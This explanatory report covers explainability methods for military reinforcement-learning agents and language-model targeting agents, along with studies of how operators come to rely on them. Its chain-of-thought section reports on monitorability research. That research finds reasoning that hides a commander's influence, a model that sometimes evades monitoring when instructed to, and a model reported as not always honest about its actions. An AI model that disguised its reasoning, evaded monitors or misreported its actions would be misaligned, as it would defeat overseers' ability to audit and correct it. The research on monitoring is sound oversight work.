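$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

In this rule, $a^*$ is the next action with the highest total value, and all components use it. If each component instead used the next action that maximized its own value, the fuel value might describe a flight in which the drone goes home, while the coverage value describes one in which it carries on.

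Suppose the army closes the airspace over one corner of the drone's patrol route. The drone can cut the corner, which saves time for the rest of the perimeter but takes it close to the closed airspace. There is a 2 percent chance that it will stray inside and incur a 50-point penalty, so the expected cost is 1 point. Or it can follow a marked boundary, which is longer but carries no such risk. With invented numbers, the values are:

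| Route | Coverage | Fuel | Boundary risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | 12 | −3 | −1 | 8 |
| Follow the boundary | 9 | −4 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | +3 | +1 | −1 | +3 |

The breakdown shows that the closure counted against cutting the corner, but only by 1 point, while better coverage and lower fuel use were worth 4. An operator who sees only the totals might think the drone had failed to register the closure. An operator who sees the breakdown may well object to such a small penalty. If the drone cuts the corner 50 times, the chance of at least one violation is about 64 percent, and a commander might consider that unacceptable however good the coverage is.

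The breakdown also shows how large the penalty would have to be to change the choice. With $P$ for the penalty, the two routes are equal when

$$12 - 3 - 0.02P = 5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = 200$$

If the penalty is above 200 points, following the boundary scores higher. At a penalty of 300, cutting the corner scores only 3. The choice also depends on the estimated risk. With the penalty left at 50, following the boundary scores higher once the chance of a violation exceeds 8 percent, which could happen if the simulator understated the gusts near the corner. Engineers would still have to retrain the policy, and this might produce a third route that passes farther from the corner.

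Reward decomposition requires little extra computation, since the network only needs a few more outputs. If the agent chooses actions directly from the total, the explanation is faithful in an important respect, because it shows the numbers the agent used to choose the action. Many agents use one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. For those agents, the breakdown describes an action's expected results, which may not be what caused the agent to choose it.

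The operator also has to understand the components. Developers often add shaping rewards for closing speed or nose angle, and a bar chart with twelve such terms would overwhelm a pilot. The display could show just enough terms to explain the choice. In the patrol example, the 3-point gain in coverage outweighs the 1-point risk, so the display could leave out fuel.

*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) uses reward decomposition to compare an agent's tactics across situations. The researchers report that the method revealed the agent's strengths and weaknesses and helped them debug it. An earlier conference paper, *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023), covered the same method. Reward decomposition is particularly well suited to debugging, because a developer who sees one component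 dominate where it should not knows which part of the reward function to examine first.

### Asking about the alternative

Someone who asks why the drone cut the corner usually wants to know why it didn't follow the boundary instead. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with a particular alternative, as in the bottom row of the patrol table. If the agent has no separate values, engineers can restore the recorded situation in the simulator, force the alternative action and let the policy continue from there. They then repeat both branches with varied wind and compare the outcomes. Four violations in 200 runs of the shorter route would put its true violation rate between about 0.8 and 5 percent, below the 8 percent at which the choice reverses.

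This takes minutes or hours, depending on the simulator, so it suits an investigation better than an engagement. The accuracy of the answer is limited by the accuracy of the simulator and its model of the enemy.

A counterfactual explanation keeps the policy fixed and looks for the smallest change in the situation that would have changed the action. With $d$ for the size of the change, the software searches for

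$$\min_{s'} d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$$

If the drone turned for home with 31 percent charge and a headwind of 9 metres per second, the software might find that the drone would have carried on with 38 percent charge. For a network with six inputs, trying 100 values of each one separately takes 600 runs, which a computer finishes almost at once. Trying every combination would take a trillion runs, so practical tools search selectively and may miss a smaller change that would also have altered the decision.

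A counterfactual question usually has several correct answers. The drone might also have carried on if the wind had dropped to 6 metres per second, and an operator who hears only about the battery will draw the wrong conclusion. The software can also return situations that could not occur. Camera images make this problem worse, because changes that nobody would notice can alter a network's output. Olson and colleagues tried to remedy this on Atari games by training a second network to generate realistic alternative screens. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining RL.

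Contrastive answers need particular care when an agent uses "offline" RL, meaning that it has learned from records and never practised. Shukla, Dozier and Henslee (2024), of the US Army's engineer research centre, study such agents in *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents*. They envisage that trained agents will suggest strategies, tactics and new uses of equipment to mission planners, and they discuss explainability according to each person's role in the chain of decisions. A planner is likely to ask why the agent rejected the usual course or did not try something bolder. If bold moves are rare in the records, the agent's estimate of their value is mostly extrapolation, and a precise comparison would hide this.

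### Showing selected episodes

A person who has to supervise a policy for months needs to know its habits more than the reason for one turn. Developers can provide a summary, which is a short set of recorded episodes chosen to show how the policy behaves. The inputs are many recorded runs and, in the common version, the agent's Q-values. The software scores each moment by how much the choice of action matters:

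$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

On a straight leg of the patrol, the values of turning left, flying on and turning right might be 20.1, 20.3 and 20.0, so the score, which is the highest value minus the lowest, is 0.3. At the closed corner, cutting the corner is worth 8, following the boundary 5 and flying straight into the closed airspace −42, so the score is 50. The software keeps the highest-scoring moments, removes near-duplicates and plays each remaining moment with a few seconds before and after it. An operator can watch ten half-minute clips in five minutes.

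Clips chosen in this way leave out routine flight, so they can make a steady policy look erratic. They can also miss dangers the agent hasn't learned to recognize. If it has never learned that a power line is dangerous, the values it assigns to its possible actions near one will be close together, and the software will leave out the moment the operator most needs to see. A tester can correct for this by adding clips of known failures and of some moments picked at random. The clips still show only what happened, so viewers will supply their own reasons for it, as they do with saliency maps.

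*Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (2024), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, China, applies a similar measure to air combat. It calculates the importance of each decision and the probability of each possible intention behind a manoeuvre. The researchers used these results to change the reward function and the training, then checked the result in simulation. The intentions come from a model that the researchers built to interpret the flight. The policy itself may not contain anything that corresponds to "evade" or "attack", so a high probability of evasion shows that a manoeuvre looks like evasion but doesn't show why the policy chose it.

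### Explaining a team

Each of these tasks is harder with several aircraft, because one aircraft's move may make sense only because of what another is about to do. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods available for such teams and adapted several to different simulated air battles. They want to connect the tactics agents learn with reasoning people can follow, both for planning and for training military personnel. SUPSI, the Swiss university behind the research, says interpretation is harder when one system manages a whole fleet. It also reports that the research won a best-paper award at a NATO symposium, which indicates military interest but does not show that pilots understand the agents better.

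*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which the US Office of Naval Research partly funded, presents a method that builds a simplified model of a team's behaviour from samples, then uses it to summarise that behaviour and answer users' questions. The method doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so a buyer could use it on a supplier's sealed product as long as the product runs in a simulator. The simplified model covers only what the samples contain, so it may omit a rare manoeuvre.

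Agents that act on their own information, without a central controller, do not always complete tasks in the same order. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng extend the summaries to show the order of tasks and which agents cooperate on them. For a group of drones, the summary might show that two of them always inspect the bridge together but that either may reach it first. An operator who has watched only one run could easily mistake its order for a rule.

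### Copying the network into a decision tree

The best-known procedure for fitting a readable tree to a network is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It needs the trained network, its Q-values and a simulator, and it produces a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. It works as follows:

1. The network flies the drone in the simulator, and the software records each situation and the action the network chose.
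2. The software fits a tree to these examples.
3. The tree flies the drone. In every situation it reaches, the software records what the network would have done there.
4. The software adds these examples to the collection, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly, and fits a new tree.
5. It repeats the last two steps many times, tests the resulting trees in the simulator and keeps the best.

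The third step is necessary because the tree makes small errors that take it to places the network never visits. If it were trained only on the network's own flights, it would have no examples of how to recover. The fourth step weights each moment using the gap between the best and worst Q-values, which is also used to select episodes for a summary. With the figures above, a moment at the closed corner counts about 170 times as much as one on the straight leg, so the tree is less likely to get most of the flight right but fail at the corner.

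Fitting decision trees takes little compute compared with the original training, but reading them may take a lot of work. A tree with up to five yes-or-no questions per decision has at most 32 rules, while one with up to twelve can have 4,096. Trees also suit a choice between a few actions much better than continuous control. If a 32-rule tree replaced Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, it could use only 32 combinations of stick, rudder and throttle.

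In *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in a simulated air battle by giving the agent a short list of actions. The aircraft could charge the enemy, fly at right angles to it on either side, guide a missile or evade one. It could also switch its radar on or off and fire or hold fire. The readable model used 16 inputs that a pilot would recognise, such as the distance to the enemy missile and whether that missile had switched on its own radar. Several of the researchers work for China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company.

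Against an expert strategy, the network won 88 percent of engagements, drew 8 percent and lost 4 percent, while the tree won 86 percent, drew 5 percent and lost 9 percent. If each figure comes from 100 engagements, chance could account for the difference in losses, so these results are too uncertain to show how much worse the tree performed. The tree and the network may also act differently despite their similar results, because two policies can win equally often with different tactics.

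Disagreement between the tree and the network matters less if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the policy and its rules are the true reasons. If the network still controls the aircraft and the tree only explains it, every disagreement produces a false explanation. A tree that matches the network in 98 percent of situations will be wrong about 20 times in a patrol of 1,000 steps. The software can run both, compare their choices and withhold the explanation when they differ.

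European developers are also interested in this method. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* presents a paper in which the project's partners extract decision trees from neural policies for routing several agents. The aim is to overcome commanders' distrust of opaque systems.

### Policies that people can read from the start

Developers can train a readable policy directly instead of fitting a readable substitute to an opaque one. Saulières found 54 papers that take the direct approach and 34 that fit a substitute. The directly trained policies take the form of rules, trees, graphs, equations or short programs. In *Explainable AI*, an account of its own projects, the US research contractor Charles River Analytics describes "Neural Program Policies" that are explainable by construction. The company has used them under a DARPA programme to learn the behaviour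 of drone swarms in cities.

A rule-based policy is harder to train because the usual algorithms improve a network by many tiny adjustments, whereas a rule such as "below 30 percent, return" either applies or does not. It may also perform worse on a complicated task. The rules also need readable inputs. A rule that begins "if there is a vehicle within 200 metres" depends on a separate component, usually a neural network, to find vehicles in the camera image. If that network mistakes a shed for a lorry, the rules will accurately show how the drone responded to the supposed lorry, but not why the network detected one.

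In a layered design, only the decisions that people most need to follow are readable. The upper level chooses a manoeuvre, and learned policies below it fly the aircraft. Saulières counts 20 such designs among the 54 papers but notes that developers originally adopted the structure to improve performance. The structure is common in air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) found that the upper level always had at least one aggressive and one defensive policy to choose from. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use the same approach for whole formations, with a commander policy that issues orders to the policies flying individual aircraft.

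Layers alone make a system only partly readable. In Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, for example, the upper level was itself a neural network. If the upper level is a short list of rules, operators can get an exact answer to "why did it start evading?", such as "a missile came within 10 kilometres", but not to "why did it evade to the left?" Saulières describes three designs in which the upper level is a conventional planner, and another that combines layers with reward decomposition so that users can ask about both the plan and individual actions.

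Fixed layers restrict what the system can discover, because the upper level can combine only the manoeuvres it has. The names developers give those manoeuvres can also mislead, because a policy labelled "evade" may fly quite differently after retraining while the screen shows the same word. An acceptance test for a layered system should therefore check that each manoeuvre still does what its name implies.

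*基于可解释分层强化学习的防空反导策略优化*, a Chinese paper on improving air and missile defence strategy with explainable layered RL, goes further by describing a system that generates written justifications for headquarters staff. It reports more interceptions, better use of ammunition and better timing against high-value targets than several optimisation methods. In the RAND study, by contrast, solvers usually beat AI at routing aircraft, though the tasks differ and the Chinese system's developers ran their own comparison. The Chinese paper's performance results do not show whether the justifications help staff officers make better decisions.

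### Which methods people have tried

The most direct evidence from users comes from RELAX (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability), a Charles River Analytics project. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Jeff Druce, a scientist at the company, says the system gives generalists and AI specialists different explanations, in graphics and text. His team built agents that performed well in some situations and badly in others. The team asked users what drove an agent's decisions and checked their answers against the known drivers. It also measured whether users deployed the agent in the right situations.

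Druce reports statistically significant gains in users' understanding, use of the agent and trust. The design is good because the researchers knew the right answers. But this is a developer's account, and it omits the number of participants, their occupations and the size of the gains. The system also combines several forms of explanation, so the result does not show which helped. JED also reports trust only for the system overall, not separately for the situations the agent handled well and those it handled badly.

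A user study also tested the multi-agent summaries of 2022 and found that the explanations helped people answer more questions about the agents correctly. The three test domains were research problems, and the study measured understanding, not performance in an operational job.

The air-combat studies rely on simulation. Selmonaj and colleagues, Saldiran and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues mention no trial with pilots in their abstracts, and Wang and colleagues tabulate their results as wins and losses. Shukla and colleagues mention no trial with planners in their abstract either, and Mehmeti and colleagues present a simulated flight without any controllers. Press coverage can give a different impression. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* reported that an experienced pilot can use the Xi'an system to pinpoint the AI's errors, but the paper's claims are based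 on simulation and comparison with other methods.

Adopting any of these methods for operators is therefore a reasonable, though uncertain, choice, and a programme that does so should budget for its own test of the prediction rate. The case for using the methods with testers and developers is stronger, because these users can check an explanation by changing the simulated situation and running the policy again.

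### Matching the method to the person

The time an operator needs to interpret an explanation usually matters more than the time needed to compute it. A gradient map takes milliseconds to produce but much longer to interpret safely, so it is unsuitable for an operator's screen during an engagement. An operator can read a named manoeuvre and one or two reward components at a glance, provided the developer built them into the system. Written sentences describing the same components would take longer to read, and someone would also have to check them if a language model wrote them.

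The table uses the roles from the requirement for the armed patrol drone:

| Role | Time available | Most suitable method | What it needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | Name of the current manoeuvre, with the one or two reward components that decided it | Layered policy and separate values, both planned before training | That the name matches the behaviour and operators predict better with it |
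| Commander | Hours | Reward breakdown of the main options, and selected episodes that include failures | Components in operational terms, and recorded runs | That the penalties reflect the commander's priorities |
| Tester | Weeks | Saliency maps for ideas, then changes to the simulated situation, counterfactual searches and a decision tree | Network and simulator | That each explanation survives the experiment |
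| Legal reviewer | Days to weeks | Readable rules for engagement limits, and the penalties for breaking them | Readable upper level and the reward function | That the learned policies beneath cannot bypass the rules |
| Maintainer | Hours | The same episodes and decision points run on the old and new versions | Both model versions and a fixed set of situations | That the set includes rare and dangerous cases |
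| Investigator | Weeks to months | Exact replay, followed by contrastive runs and counterfactual searches | Flight logs, the model version and the right processor | That the replay reproduces the recorded action first |

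## Explanations from language-model agents

A user can ask a language-model agent why it recommended something and get an answer in plain sentences within seconds, without a saliency map or decision tree. Developers train the models behind these agents partly by RL, so, as with the patrol drone, nobody wrote down the rule that produced the recommendation. The same network generates both the recommendation and the explanation, and the explanation can leave out something that influenced the recommendation, even though it seems to supply the missing rule.

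### What the Pentagon has deployed

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders "clearly presented options" within seconds, but commanders make the decisions. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

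The announcement does not specify whether an option comes with reasons, links to sources or an estimate of confidence. It also doesn't name the language models, so the connection with RL is an inference from how companies usually train such models. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. OpenAI states that it trains its reasoning models through RL. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000 agents (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

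Agent Network builds on Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video and satellite images on one screen. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September and that officials credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a separate tool proposes which weapon to assign to each target.

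The software that draws the boxes learned from labelled images, not by RL. A box shows the operator where to look but doesn't explain why the software classified an object as a launcher. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. For a recommendation drawn from text, the equivalent of the yellow box would be a link to the passage it relies on.

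### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In RL terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to possible tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

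$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In a common form of training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a program that checks a calculation, or another model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the average $\bar{r}$ for the group, using the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ as the unit:

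$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network roughly in the direction

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

which makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

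A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how such models learn through RL to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The chain of thought can affect the answer because the tokens the model has already written are part of the input when it generates the next one. In a long calculation, the model can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

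However, the credit assignment problem returns here, because this version of the method gives every token of a correct answer the same 1.73, including any reasoning that did not affect the answer. Suppose a headquarters asks which of two bridges its drones should watch, and the prompt mentions that the commander favours the northern one. The remark may lead the model to choose the northern bridge while its written reasoning discusses only traffic. If the northern bridge is the right answer, training makes both the choice and the reasoning about traffic more likely. A grader that gives well-argued answers higher scores adds to the problem, because it rewards persuasive reasons whether or not they led to the choice.

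The operator may see only the final answer and any reasons it includes. If she asks for reasons later, the model reads its earlier recommendation and writes a justification, much as it could for someone else's.

### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful without knowing everything that happens inside the network. They change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint, then measure whether the answers shift and check whether the written reasoning reveals the influence. OpenAI used this design in a set of tests it published in 2025. A second model, called the monitor, reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint mattered. Other tests in the set cover, for example, whether a program the model wrote cheats on its task.

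To penalise both missed influences and false alarms, the score multiplies the share of real influences that the monitor detects by the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 percent of real influences and clears 90 percent of unaffected cases scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the unaffected ones.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that think longer are usually easier to monitor, and that RL at the scale then in use did not appear to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needs more compute. Asking models follow-up questions also made them easier to monitor.

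OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

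In two tests, it did not. One examined how the patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions. Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale, like the traffic argument for the commander's preferred bridge. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. In such a case, an operator who reads only final answers might therefore learn more from Astra than from Sol, even though an auditor who reads the chain of thought would learn less.

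A related experiment measured how well models follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. When researchers told Astra not to think about a factual question, its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly. When they instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

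The developer ran these tests on its own models. The reader in the main tests was another model, not an operator, and the results cover tasks such as health questions and coding. They cannot show how often a battle-management agent gives a misleading reason, and it is not public whether Agent Network uses Astra. A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A buyer who compared the two models only on behaviour would prefer Astra and might not notice that it is harder for an auditor to monitor.

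### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

If a grader reads a model's chain of thought and deducts points for suspicious passages, the model can raise its score by omitting those passages while behaving as before. For this reason, guidelines that OpenAI proposed on 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't establish how any particular military model was trained, so a buyer would have to ask its supplier.

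The practice removes one incentive to disguise the reasoning, but it does not reward the model for mentioning everything that influenced it. The grader still has to read the final answer, which contains the explanation most operators will read, so training can make that explanation more pleasing without making it more accurate.

Network design also affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and can do more computation before the model writes a word. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would extend the technique until no one could read a model's reasoning steps. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described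 evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. A defence buyer could ask for the results of those evaluations with every new version of a model.

### What an operator can check

Suppose an agent recommends a building as a target because, it writes, three reports identify it as an ammunition store. An operator can do several things that do not depend on believing this account:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
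|---|---|---|
| Open the cited sources | A report that doesn't exist, is out of date or says something else | Contrary reports that the agent did not cite |
| Look at the underlying data | An image that shows a different building, or two reports that repeat the same informant | Errors in the original data |
| Compare other options | A safer choice, or another explanation for the lorries outside | Options that the agent never generated |
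| Rerun with changed inputs | Whether a report, or a superior's remark, affects the recommendation | Whether the recommendation is right |

Opening the sources takes the least preparation if the agent links to the exact passage. The second check is stronger because three citations may all rest on the same piece of evidence. Software can do some of this checking. NDTV reports that under the April targeting doctrine, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, and that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public maps to flag anomalies for human review. A map might show, for example, that the building is now a clinic, even when the agent's reasons are convincing.

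An agent can make its preferred option look good by listing two poor ones beside it, so alternatives are useful only if they are serious. Scale AI, which develops planning agents for the Pentagon, proposes that agents run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test courses of action (Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*). This is a vendor's plan, not a test result. Still, planners could rerun such simulations with their own options, which they could not do if the agent gave only written reasons.

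The only direct test of the agent's stated reason is to rerun the agent without the information it cited. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one rerun proves little. For example, an agent might recommend the building in 18 of 20 runs with the full input, 17 without the report it called decisive, and 7 without a line mentioning the commander's suspicion. With 20 runs of each version, a gap of up to about five could be chance, so removing the report had no visible effect, but removing the line about the commander's suspicion apparently did. The operator should also remove all three reports together, since any one of them might be enough to support the recommendation.

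To repeat a run, an investigator needs the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and the model version. The model version will be harder to preserve if the Pentagon replaces models within 30 days of a new release. These records also show what the agent did, which may differ from what it reported doing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, was not always honest with users about its actions.

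Some of an agent's claims about its own work are implausible. If an agent writes that it compared every order in which a convoy could visit 15 sites, it is claiming to have compared more than a trillion routes. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that some tasks exceed what a language model can compute, because it can perform only so many operations per token. An agent can partly avoid this limit by calling a conventional solver, and the log would show whether it did.

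### Whether the reasons help or mislead

One argument for showing operators an agent's reasons is that there is too much text for them to read. At two minutes a page, reading Maven's daily intake would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. A reason that names a report, a date and a place narrows an operator's search and gives her claims she can check. Even an incomplete reason can reveal a mistake, such as confusing two towns with the same name.

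Written reasoning also carries information that actions lack. In the Astra tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. This suggests that chains of thought are most informative on difficult problems, which the model needs to work through in writing. The model may answer an easy question, like the one Astra answered while describing a desk, without writing any useful reasoning.

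However, a language model can write equally fluently whether its evidence is strong or weak. Its reasons also direct the operator towards the evidence that supports its recommendation. If the agent cites three reports and ignores a fourth report that the building is a clinic, she can confirm all three and become more confident in a wrong answer. She most needs to search independently for contrary evidence, but the agent's stated reason gives her little cause to do so.

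She may not have time for it anyway. Tom's Hardware reports an official's claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that one Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. That is enough time to read a paragraph and perhaps open one source, but not to compare two reports properly or repeat the analysis 20 times.

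Supervisors face the same problem with the agents as a group. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Washington Technology that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A headquarters could at least run the slower checks on a random sample of recommendations and on every unusual one. The screen could also show the source passages and any contrary reports before the agent's argument, and mark every claim that has no source.

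## Testing whether explanations improve operators' judgement

A headquarters may show operators source passages before an agent's argument so that they reject more bad recommendations. To test whether this works, it has to compare operators' decisions when the system is right with their decisions when it is wrong. Asking operators whether they prefer the new screen is not a substitute, because people can like an explanation, trust the system more after reading it, and then accept more of its mistakes.

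### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

| Outcome | Usual measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of clarity, detail and usefulness | Whether the person understood the system |
| Reporting trust | Questionnaire | Whether the system deserves that trust in this situation |
| Predicting the system | Guessing its next action before seeing it | Whether the person would stop a bad action |
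| Deciding better | Final decisions checked against known right answers | Which part of the explanation helped |

Researchers often collect several of these measures in one session. In a ten-minute study, *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had participants predict whether an agent would go up or down, then rate the explanations on five-point scales. One scale measured trust and the others measured qualities such as completeness and usefulness, so an average of all the scales would mix trust with how much participants liked the explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) set out separate hypotheses about its 70 participants' satisfaction, trust, mental effort and ability to find the cause of an agent's failure.

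In *This Is My Robot*, a master's thesis, US Marine officer Yurkovich (2020) measured trust with a common survey of 12 questions scored from 1 to 7. The average score cannot show whether trust is calibrated to the agent's reliability. Suppose pilots rate their trust in an agent at 6 in clear conditions, where it is right 95 percent of the time, and at 5.9 under jamming, where it is right 60 percent of the time. The average is high, but their trust hardly changes when the agent becomes much less reliable. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. Yurkovich describes an experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder in which people more often chose search plans that humans had helped to train, yet said they trusted them less than plans from an algorithm alone.

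Researchers can check people's predictions of an agent's moves against what the agent does. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better with saliency maps of the game's objects than with plain screenshots.

Explanations can make people more confident without improving their skill. In *ACTER* (2024), people studied crashes of a simulated car and had to identify which earlier action to change and how to prevent the crash. Those whose explanations included a better action succeeded in 42.59 percent of cases, compared with 42.22 percent for those whose explanations left it out, but the first group reported significantly higher confidence.

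Testers need cases with known answers to measure decisions. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) had participants report abnormal behaviour by RL agents, then calculated the share of abnormal decisions that participants found and the share of their reports that were false alarms. Participants also took an agent's place in the game, on the theory that people who knew its limits would win more often.

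### Two rates that separate good reliance from bad

When a system gives advice, testers can record the operator's decision before and after the advice appears. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, use two rates based on this comparison. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of good advice that people accept after starting with a wrong answer:

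$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the system right}}$$

Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the system advises something wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the system wrong}}$$

Suppose that operators and a route planner disagree 100 times over which of two routes is safer. The planner is right in 60 cases and the operator in 40. With invented results:

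| | Switched correctly, of 60 | Held correctly, of 40 | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45 (RAIR 75%) | 18 (RSR 45%) | 63 |
| Persuasive explanation | 54 (RAIR 90%) | 8 (RSR 20%) | 62 |
| Always follow the planner | 60 (RAIR 100%) | 0 (RSR 0%) | 60 |

The operators who read the explanations trust the planner more and get one fewer case right. They wrongly follow the planner 32 times and wrongly overrule it 6 times, compared with 22 and 15 for operators without explanations. If wrongly following the planner is three times as harmful as wrongly overruling it, the weighted total of mistakes is 102 with explanations and 81 without.

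The verdict on the explanation also depends on how good the planner is. If the planner is right in a share $q$ of the disagreements, the two groups do equally well when

$$0.75q + 0.45(1-q) = 0.90q + 0.20(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.625$$

With a planner that is right in 80 percent of disagreements, the explanation would raise the operators' score from 69 to 76 percent but make them worse at telling good advice from bad. They would follow 90 percent of the good advice instead of 75 percent, and 80 percent of the bad instead of 55 percent, so the gap between the two would shrink from 20 points to 10. A buyer might call the higher score a success, although operators would score 80 percent by obeying the planner every time.

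### A comparison from drone security

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar fall in self-reliance among people auditing alerts about attacks on a drone's network, though the alerts came from a classifier rather than an RL policy.

The 57 participants had some experience of AI or machine learning, and each judged the same 20 alerts. The researchers chose 14 alerts on which the classifier was right and six on which it was wrong. They mixed cases of high and low confidence so that participants could not simply trust the confident verdicts. One group saw only the verdict, and another had a dashboard of explanations, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. A third group could ask a language-model chatbot about the same evidence.

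| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation, the chatbot and the dashboard, helped people make more correct decisions. But anyone who accepted every verdict from the classifier would have been right 70 percent of the time, and the chatbot group did only about as well as that. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this problem, because average trust scores were nearly the same for the chatbot (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20).

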